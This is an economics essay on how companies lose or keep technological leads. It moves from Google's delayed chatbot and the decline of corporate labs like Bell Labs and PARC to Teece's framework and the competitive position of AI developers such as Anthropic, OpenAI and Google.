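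Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the researchers involved, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to let the public use it. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

Shazeer also co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others, and all eight had left Google by the end of 2023. Several started AI companies, including Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere. Lukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI.

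OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting soon afterwards, Google's leaders said a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Their concern was reasonable. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's own chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

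Google also had profits to protect. It earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click them. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

ChatGPT's launch moved Google from the left-hand column of the table above to the right-hand one. Now that a rival had launched, holding back no longer protected Google's old profit. The replacement effect predicts that Google would then release its own chatbot, and it opened Bard to the public within four months. The timing also fits the explanation that Google had held back out of concern for its reputation, because ChatGPT showed that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, which would have made Google's managers less worried.

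Google then put far more effort into catching up than Xerox put into computers. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, and in December it launched its Gemini models. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back. Gemini 3 came top in many tests on its release in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive told his staff that OpenAI faced a "code red". Rivals soon passed Gemini 3 on some of those tests.

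In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini. Google remains one of the leading developers, although the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic have often scored higher.

So Google lost its technical lead in chatbots and its chance to dominate that market from the start, but kept its laboratory and its search business. I would call this an unusually strong recovery. Google designed its own AI chips, had the money to buy many more, and could put a new model in front of billions of people who already used its search engine and phones. Xerox had nothing comparable in personal computers. While Google was catching up, its search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024.

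The recovery could still become expensive. Google now puts AI summaries above many of its search results, and the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with a summary and in 15 per cent of those without one. The figures show how quickly a summary can change what people do on the page where Google makes most of its money, though they don't show a loss of advertising income, because most of those links earn Google nothing.

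## Why firms cut research that leaks

Google could spend heavily on catching up with OpenAI because its search business was still growing. A company whose main business is shrinking has less to spend each year, and its laboratory tends to shrink too.

Copying can reduce a company's research in two ways. It pushes down prices, which leaves the company with less money. It also makes each discovery worth less to the company that paid for it, so even a rich company may put its money elsewhere. Suppose a $1 million research project would save a company $1.6 million in developing its own products. If the results also help a rival take $800,000 of the company's profit, the company loses $200,000 on the project.

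### When the research budget depends on the lead

The simple model of catching up treated the leader's speed, *v*, as fixed. Now suppose that a bigger lead pays for more research. Let *b* be the yearly progress that the leader can fund from other income, and *f* the extra progress that each point of lead pays for:

v = b + f × G

As long as *d* is larger than *f*, the lead now settles at:

G = (b − u) / (d − f)

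Suppose the leader can always fund 7.5 points of progress a year, and each point of lead pays for another half a point. Against the follower in the starting case (u = 6, d = 0.8), the leader settles 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 points ahead and gains 10 points a year. These results match the earlier ones, but they differ when knowledge leaks faster.

| Leakage rate *d* | Lead with a fixed research budget | Lead when the budget depends on it |
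|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 points, or 6 months | 5 points, or 6 months |
| 1.0 | 4 points, or 5 months | 3 points, or 4 months |
| 1.6 | 2.5 points, or 3 months | 1.4 points, or 2 months |

Losing other income does even more damage. If *b* falls from 7.5 to 5.5, the leader can no longer match the follower's own research without the income from its lead. The lead then disappears in less than five years, even with the same leakage. These numbers are made up, but they suggest how much AT&T's telephone income protected Bell Labs.

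### How far corporate research declined

American companies have moved away from research since the 1980s, though more gradually than the closure of famous laboratories suggests. Arora and colleagues report from government figures that basic and applied research fell from about 30 per cent of business research and development (R&D) in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. The rest was development, which turns existing knowledge into products. A newer edition of the figures shows that the share had already fallen to about 20 per cent by 2008 and then levelled off.

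Companies' total spending on research grew during the 1980s and then hardly changed between 1990 and 2010, while their spending on development kept rising.

Scientific publishing declined more steeply. Among listed American companies that did R&D, papers per company fell by about 20 per cent a decade from 1980 to 2006, or roughly 44 per cent over the whole period. The fall was steeper still in the most influential journals. Fortune 500 companies' share of the R&D 100 awards, which go to the best new technologies of the year, also fell, from 41 per cent in 1971 to 6 per cent in 2006.

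Secrecy can't explain the spending figures, because they count research whether or not anyone publishes it. It may explain why a company stops publishing, and managers did come to rely more on secrecy between the Yale survey and 1994.

### Do companies do less research when rivals use it?

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, tested this on 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They matched about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' researchers with the patents that cited them. They took a citation in a company's own patent as a sign that the company had used the research. When another company's patent cited the paper, they weighted the citation by how closely the two companies' products competed.

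Much of the outside use did little harm. Companies with cited papers averaged 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after this weighting.

Companies went on to publish more when they used more of their own research, and less when rivals used it. For an average company, one extra citation from a close rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one extra citation from its own patents with about 0.33 more. About two uses by the company itself would therefore offset three by rivals. Stock market investors also valued research more highly when the company used it and less when rivals did.

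A promising field could distort these results, because the company and its rivals would do more work in it. The researchers therefore used differences in state tax credits, which make R&D cheaper for some rivals than for others without making the science more promising. With this method, the estimated effect of rivals' use roughly doubled. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that leakage caused companies to cut research. The peer-reviewed version, by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), reaches the same general conclusion.

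The 2020 manuscript's estimate of how much leakage contributed to the overall decline is less convincing. Over the period, rivals' use of corporate science rose by about 350 per cent and companies' use of their own by about 150 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in rivals' citations is associated with a 0.146 per cent fall in papers, so the manuscript multiplies 0.146 by 350 to get about 50 per cent. It then subtracts about 12 per cent for companies' greater use of their own research and suggests that the two changes could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline.

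That multiplication works only for small changes. A rise of 350 per cent means 4.5 times as many citations. The manuscript's equation gives 4.5^(−0.146) = 0.80, a fall of 20 per cent in papers instead of 50. Companies' greater use of their own research adds back about 8 per cent, leaving a net fall of roughly 13 per cent. Papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60 per cent, so leakage probably explains closer to a fifth of the decline than two-fifths.

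Research seems to leak faster than it used to. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, pointed out in 1995 that hardly anyone else worked on xerography while Xerox was bringing it to market, so Xerox could patent many related techniques. When IBM's Zurich laboratory announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, other groups, including one at Bell Labs, made important further discoveries within weeks, so IBM would have had to share the profits if the field had become a large business.

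Corporate research declined least in the life sciences, where patents protect inventions best. This fits the idea that companies keep paying for research they can protect, though drug companies may also have had more promising science to work on.

### Bell Labs after the break-up

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984 to settle an antitrust lawsuit the government had brought ten years earlier. It kept Bell Labs, its long-distance business and its equipment maker, Western Electric. Seven new regional companies took over local service and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

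Many people feared that Bell Labs would lose its funding and give up long-range research after the break-up of AT&T. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found little sign of this up to 1990. They compared patents in the fields where Bell had been active with patents in closely related fields where it hadn't. After AT&T agreed to the break-up in 1982, American inventors filed about 19 per cent more patents in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict, or 1,065 more a year. Companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase.

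After the break-up, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected, a fall of 24 per cent. But they filed about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth for citations, a group that had averaged 42.5 a year before the break-up. *Fortune* reported in 1989 that AT&T had raised its R&D budget from about $2 billion a year to $2.7 billion, and that about 10 per cent of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research.

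The estimates for Bell itself are less certain than those for the whole industry. No other company was much like Bell, so Watzinger and Schnitzer compared its patents with a mix of other companies' patents. For total patents, the mix was about half IBM, two-fifths Kodak and the rest General Electric, so a surge in patenting at IBM would make Bell look worse.

In 1996 AT&T separated its equipment business as a new company, Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs. Lucent prospered while telephone companies were building networks for the internet. When the boom ended, they stopped buying, and Lucent lost about $28 billion in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. The French company Alcatel merged with Lucent in 2006, and two years later the merged company withdrew from basic research in materials physics. Nokia took over the company in 2016, and Bell Labs is now Nokia's research arm.

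### IBM Research and PARC

IBM lost about $16 billion between 1991 and 1993, as cheaper computers took business from its mainframes. It cut spending on research, development and engineering from about $6.5 billion in 1992 to $4.4 billion in 1994. Under Louis Gerstner, who became chief executive in 1993, the research laboratories turned towards work that IBM could sell sooner. IBM recovered and kept IBM Research, which still does long-range work in areas such as quantum computing.

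In 2002, when Xerox was in serious financial trouble, it made PARC a separate subsidiary and expected the lab to earn money from outside clients. Xerox donated PARC to SRI International in April 2023.

### Why the laboratories shrank

In all three cases, the deepest cuts followed trouble in the owner's main business. Xerox kept PARC for more than 40 years after Apple's visits. Leaks may have made PARC less valuable to Xerox, but the decline of the copier and printer business explains the timing much better.

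The loss of monopoly funding is the explanation that best fits Bell Labs, though its full effect took a long time. In the 1980s, AT&T could still pay for research with revenue from long-distance calls. After 1996, the laboratory depended on an equipment maker whose sales could collapse in a year. Monopoly could also keep research from being used. Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret for fear that customers would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded.

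Shareholder pressure helps explain IBM's research cuts, and it began before the company's losses. Ralph Gomory, a former head of IBM Research, told Arora and colleagues that IBM played down its Nobel Prize-winning microscope to investors because it feared its share price would fall. In 1993 the economist Michael Jensen argued that IBM, Kodak and Xerox had spent more on R&D and equipment than it was worth to their shareholders. Investors could reasonably object to research that made money mainly for other companies, so this pressure may partly have been a response to leakage.

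Better universities and start-ups gave companies another way to get new ideas. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that companies in the 1920s and 1930s were more likely to invest in science where American universities were weak. This was especially true of large companies in industries with few competitors. If weak universities helped lead companies to build laboratories, stronger ones could make those laboratories less necessary. Universities improved gradually, so their improvement can't explain the sudden cuts at IBM or Lucent, but it may explain why few companies rebuilt their laboratories once business recovered.

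Some economists doubt that central laboratories were declining, or that they did their owners much good. *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity*, a preliminary draft by Knott and Vinokurova (2021), used old industry directories to count laboratories that reported to headquarters instead of to a single division. The share of R&D-performing public companies with such a laboratory rose from about 15 per cent in 1975 to 35 per cent in 1995, then fell slightly by 1997.

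They also measured how much a company's revenue rises when it spends 1 per cent more on R&D. They found that the rise was about 3.5 per cent smaller at companies with a central laboratory than at similar companies without one, a difference they consider negligible.

We can probably learn little about Bell Labs from these results. The companies with central laboratories were on average half as large as the others and 40 per cent younger, so many of the laboratories were presumably the only one a small company had. The count also lists IBM as having a laboratory both before and after its cuts. And revenue over a few years is a poor test of research that may take 20 years to make money. The draft is still a useful warning that a few celebrated laboratories can decline without the number of laboratories falling.

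### What pays for AI research

AI developers face much faster price falls than the makers of copiers or mainframes did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of this is due to better chips and more efficient models rather than copying.

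Prices for new models have been much steadier. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for each of its main Sonnet models from March 2024 to September 2025, while the models improved a great deal. Customers will pay for a better model, but a developer that stopped improving would soon have to sell at a small fraction of its old price. Copying can therefore push a developer to spend more on research, at least while a short lead earns enough to fund the research for the next one.

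So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its costs. Its accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares on the stock market. The table uses figures from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
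| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | Almost $9 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $693 million |

Anthropic's computing costs were almost twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and a little over half of its revenue a year later. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. These costs cover answering customers' requests as well as research, so they don't show how fast research spending grew.

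Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, mostly because of an accounting rule. Investors hold bonds they can exchange for shares, and the rise in the bonds' value counts as a loss (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026).

Outside investors still matter a great deal. Anthropic has raised $141 billion since its founding and had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which equals about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. It will need much more revenue, more investment or both, and it hopes to raise about $100 billion from the share sale. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter.

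There is no public evidence that leakage has yet reduced research spending at any leading AI developer. Even so, a developer might have earned more and spent more on research if rivals had copied less. Developers have responded to leakage by publishing less about their methods, which protects their research without cutting it.

Some smaller developers have stopped training large models, partly because they could use someone else's. Character.AI said in August 2024 that it would rely more on other companies' models, and its interim chief executive later blamed the cost of training. The Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training its own large models and began building products on DeepSeek's. These decisions show that the availability of a good, cheap model can lead a company to stop training its own. But both companies were followers, so they aren't examples of a leader cutting research because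 others copied it.

The leaders could face a similar choice if investors lost confidence before revenue caught up with their commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45 per cent over the previous quarter, which he considers disappointing by the company's standards. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it filed, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

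## What protects a lead

A company can earn good profits from a product that is easy to copy if it controls something else that the copiers need. The economist David Teece developed this idea in 1986 to explain why inventors often earn less from a new product than followers or suppliers do. It applies to AI developers because many of them rely on other companies for computing power and customers.

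### Teece's framework

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, begins with how easily others can copy an invention, which depends on the technology as well as the law. Teece thinks strong protection is the exception. Coca-Cola has it because the company can sell its drink without revealing the formula for the syrup. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems, is almost impossible to protect, because anyone who reads a description can use it.

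He then asks whether the industry has a dominant design, the version of a product that most buyers expect, such as the Model T Ford. Before there is one, a follower can alter the inventor's product and find the version that buyers prefer. De Havilland's Comet carried passengers years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and Boeing's design won. Once there is a dominant design, companies compete more on price, and large specialised factories matter more.

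The inventor's profit then depends heavily on who owns the complementary assets. Some of these are generic. A running-shoe factory can make almost any model, so an inventor can hire one on ordinary terms. Other assets are specialised, such as the repair shops for Mazda's rotary engine, which needed equipment that was of little use without the engine.

Bargaining power depends on which side has more alternatives. Suppose a new machine could earn $100 million a year, but only with the help of a hospital sales network. If one company can make the machine and five own suitable networks, the maker can keep most of the money by threatening to go to another network. If five companies can make the machine and only one owns a suitable network, the network's owner can keep most of the money by threatening to go to another maker.

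Teece therefore advises an inventor with weak protection to buy or build the scarce assets before competitors copy the invention, if time and money allow. Renting them from a partner is cheaper, but the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor.

### How EMI lost the CT scanner

EMI, a British company best known for its records, is Teece's classic case. In the late 1960s one of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, found a way to turn X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. EMI introduced its CT scanner in the United States in 1973.

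General Electric began taking orders for a competing scanner in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost first place to Technicare, which GE quickly overtook. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. The same year, the collapse of EMI's scanner business drove the company into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries, and GE later bought what remained of the scanner business.

EMI's scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so it required a lot of training and servicing. EMI couldn't provide these and was slow to see how much they mattered. GE and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. They could also work out the scanner's main features from EMI's machine. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and EMI kept earning royalties, but most of the profit went to others. Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner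 such as Siemens.

EMI had other problems at the same time. In 1977 the American government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which severely reduced the market. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, blame the race itself, because EMI spent all its revenue from the invention on staying ahead. Sales and service probably explain why established equipment makers beat EMI, but Technicare had both and still lost its lead almost immediately.

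It is also hard to tell in advance which assets will matter most. Teece's example of a follower that won was IBM, whose PC he thought might have "irreversibly eclipsed Apple". IBM soon lost control of the PC to Intel and Microsoft. The framework can explain this in hindsight, since Intel owned the processor and Microsoft the operating system, but in the mid-1980s IBM's name and sales force looked more valuable.

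### A lead that lasted

EMI, Xerox PARC and Bell Labs are famous partly because of what their owners lost, so a list of such cases can't show how often leaders fall, or whether the supposed causes also occur at companies that stay ahead. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by Nvidia and others, is a useful comparison. It has led the industry in manufacturing the most advanced chips since about 2018, when it overtook Intel.

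To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is their only commercial source. The machines create the light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin, then direct it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Getting these machines is a serious obstacle for a new chipmaker, but Intel and Samsung also buy them, so the machines don't explain TSMC's lead over those two companies.

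Accumulated know-how explains more. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and engineers spend years finding and removing the causes of defects. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a chip, the share of good chips is roughly:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Take a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of the chips work. With 0.2, only 20 per cent do, so a factory with twice the defects gets less than half as many chips from the same machines. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the two figures are 90 and 82 per cent. (Manufacturers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged part, so real losses are smaller.)

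TSMC's customers also find it hard to leave. They design each chip for a particular manufacturing process, and moving a chip to Samsung or Intel means redoing and retesting much of the design. TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own, so Nvidia and Apple can show it their designs without helping a competitor.

Finally, a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and a new entrant would have to pay for one while its yields were still poor. GlobalFoundries, an American rival, stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. Even Intel had TSMC make the main part of some of its laptop processors in 2024.

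TSMC has suffered some of the same losses as the labs that declined. Liang Mong-song, one of its senior research managers, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then produced its next generation of chips slightly before TSMC did. TSMC kept its customers, its factories and most of its engineers, and it recovered within a few years. Looking only at labs that failed would leave out cases like this and could overstate the damage such departures do.

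One success can't show how common lasting leads are. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, offers a slightly broader sample of six industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, competition or regulation eventually left the builders with thin profits. Cloud companies avoided this by making it expensive for customers to leave, and TSMC avoided it by gaining a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip manufacturing.

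### Can AI developers rely on secrecy?

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to AI. They think developers are fairly well protected for now, because their weights and training data are secret and much of the skill is tacit. They expect this protection to weaken as engineers change jobs.

Their evidence includes the leak of Meta's first Llama model. In early 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Within a month, other groups had released many modified versions. By the end of 2023, 30 per cent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups used Llama or one of two models derived from it.

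Customers still kept buying from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after Llama's weights leaked. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that a leak can help many newcomers without the leaders losing their market. But Llama wasn't the best model at the time, and a leak of a leading model's weights might do its owner much more harm.

They think the transformer may already be AI's dominant design, though a better one could still replace it. If they are right, Teece's framework suggests looking next at the complementary assets.

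### Computing power and capital

Anthropic relies heavily on rented computing power, and its largest suppliers include some of its main competitors. The table shows five of the contracts described in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
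| SpaceXAI | Nvidia's | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | Google's TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | Various, including its own Trainium | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia's | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |

SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude. From early 2027, either SpaceXAI or Anthropic can end their computing contract with 90 days' notice, so a rival could withdraw computing power worth about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic is much more firmly committed to Google and Amazon, because it must pay them a minimum amount whether or not it uses their machines.

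Anthropic's total commitments had reached $895.4 billion by its amended filing of 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It also returned to an operating loss that quarter, losing $567 million.

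OpenAI has depended even more on one supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts, published by the journalist Ed Zitron and checked by the *Financial Times*, in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft. Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips and owns a large network of data centres, although it still needs TSMC to make the chips.

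The analyst Benedict Evans argued in May 2025 that access to capital is the only thing that protects the leading AI labs, and he described their models as commodities (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*). Anthropic has that access, having raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, plus $26 billion from a group of companies that included Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC.

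But capital is a generic asset, and any company that investors trust can raise it. It seems to be necessary for staying near the front, but not enough to get there. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

Anthropic's suppliers also own a good deal of the company. Amazon and Google each hold shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Most holders of the non-voting shares are what Anthropic calls strategic business partners, who benefit if the company succeeds.

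### Chips and export controls

Chip suppliers hold the scarcest asset. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025 and would take 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have contracts for several years ahead, which a newcomer can't quickly match.

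TSMC and Nvidia ration their chips instead of raising prices until demand falls, apparently because they want the market to grow. A supplier that charges less than buyers would pay leaves some of the profit from scarcity to its customers, so Garicano and Saa-Requejo are only partly right to conclude that suppliers collect it. If a developer has a contract at $2 an hour for a chip that now rents for $3, it gains $1 an hour over a rival without one. Long contracts are therefore one scarce asset that a developer can own, though they become a burden if chip prices fall.

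Teece observed that a company can rarely gain exclusive control of a vital asset without a government's help. American export controls provide such help. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, though it has changed the rules several times. The Dutch government has also kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

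The controls have slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of rules. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made a phone chip for Huawei using a process roughly as advanced as TSMC's from 2018. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

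Chinese developers have also rented computing power abroad, but they have much less money than American ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

Export controls protect American developers from Chinese rivals, but they don't protect Anthropic from Google. Governments can also relax them at any time.

### Data and distribution

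A developer can use customers' conversations and corrections to improve its models. In principle, this could make a lead grow by itself, because a better model attracts more users and more users provide more data. Google's search engine benefited this way.

Much of the most useful data belongs to business customers, whose contracts usually bar developers from training on it. Narayanan and Kapur note that a developer could start learning from an industry's data if just one customer in that industry accepted a good enough offer. Developers have more freedom to train on ordinary users' chats, but outsiders have no good measure of how much these chats improve a model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think coding may be an exception where use does give developers a growing advantage.

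Distribution belongs more clearly to particular companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, and these sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's fees to partners of all kinds rose by $2.7 billion in a year.

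Anthropic has therefore found partners that already had the customers, as Teece thought EMI should have done. It also runs the risk he described, because all three cloud companies sell competing models, can see Anthropic's prices and could favour their own products.

Google and Microsoft can also add AI to software that businesses already pay for, so customers may feel they are getting it free. OpenAI has more direct contact with its customers, because most of its revenue has long come from ChatGPT.

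### Can customers leave?

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future work.

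The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that the previous year's customers now spend about nine times as much in total, even after counting those who left. This figure is better evidence of rapid growth than of customer loyalty. If ten customers each spent $10, then five left and the other five each raised their spending to $180, the rate would still be 900 per cent.

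PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, argues that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, is much harder to replace than a model because programmers build it into the systems that test and release their software. PitchBook puts the tool's share of the business market for AI coding at 54 per cent and expects its ability to keep customers to outlast any lead in test scores.

Anthropic's recent results give some reason to doubt that a leading lab can keep its customers. Its revenue grew by about 140 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but much more slowly in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's models were improving, though he notes that summer may also have reduced use. If he is right, customers can shift their spending within months.

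However, prices suggest that customers don't treat all models as interchangeable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that a million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model.

### Who will keep the profit?

Azoulay and colleagues expect a few large companies to dominate the most capable models, because newcomers will lack computing power, data and other assets. They also think strict safety rules could strengthen the leaders, as European privacy law did among web services. In 2024 they thought the best hope for open competition was a single "rogue" giant such as Meta. Chinese developers have since published many strong models, so competition has held up better than they expected on this point.

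A market with few sellers can still be unprofitable. Narayanan and Kapur explain why with the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. Suppose two developers have identical models that cost $1 per million tokens to run. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.90 and take all the customers. They keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1, which leaves almost nothing to pay for training.

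They also argue that developers couldn't make up for low margins with high sales. To recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years at a net margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. This calculation appears to count the investment twice, because net margin is already calculated after depreciation. Without the double counting, the revenue needed would be lower, though still very large.

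Current prices are far above the cost of running the models. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Narayanan and Kapur say such margins are temporary because they depend on computing power being scarce and models improving quickly. SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to keep margins high. It will be easier to tell who is right when the supply of computing power catches up with demand.

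Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the gains to go to chip suppliers and to organisations that use AI well, rather than to developers. They think a better model is often less useful than a better way of organising work. For example, the American government spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records from 2009, yet doctors still spend about half their day on the records. But their argument depends on customers being able to switch developers easily, and developers are working hard to change that.

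Narayanan and Kapur think developers can escape low prices by selling applications instead of access to a model. An AI agent that works with every team in a company would learn how the company operates, and a replacement would have to learn it all from scratch. Anthropic launched such a product, Claude Tag, in June 2026. Narayanan and Kapur's historical argument is open to question, because their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation did more than competition to limit what railways and telephone companies earned. Their account of developers' plans is still convincing, and if those plans succeed, customers could end up paying more because they can't leave.

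The move into applications should be easiest for Google, which already owns chips, data centres and widely used office software. Anthropic and OpenAI have to find ways to keep customers while renting much of their computing power. By moving into applications, Anthropic also competes more directly with Microsoft and Google in office software, while relying on their clouds and Amazon's for nearly half its sales.

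## How long leads in AI have lasted

Customers can leave a developer only if a rival offers something as good, so it matters how quickly rivals catch up. Researchers have tracked how long each leading model keeps its lead and how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

### Turnover at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader from then until June 2026. The median leader in that period held the lead for about seven weeks, and the longest, OpenAI's o1, held it for 98 days.

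Companies held the lead for longer than single models did, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model with a newer one. Going by release dates, this accounted for seven of the 17 changes in the lead, and the other ten passed it from one company to another. OpenAI led without a break for 194 days from September 2024 and for 216 days from April 2025. Google ended the first run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second with Gemini 3 Pro.

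Two of the ten changes of lead between companies seem to have happened on the same day, 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 points higher. If we ignore that exchange, OpenAI also led from December 2025 until the count ended. It was ahead for at least two-thirds of the period.

Some of the leads were too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and it recalculates old scores as new results come in. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but a later version of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The margin of error on each score spans more than ten points.

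Which lab leads also depends on who tests the models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Astra led on Epoch's index.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To compute a lag, take an open-weight model that came out on date *D* with a score of *S*, and find *T*, the first date on which any closed model scored at least *S*:

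lag = D − T

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scores 152.7 on Epoch's index. Closed models first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.4. The best closed model in October had reached 150.5. GLM-5.2 was therefore 210 days, or about seven months, behind the closed models.

Epoch AI uses a more lenient method that allows for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

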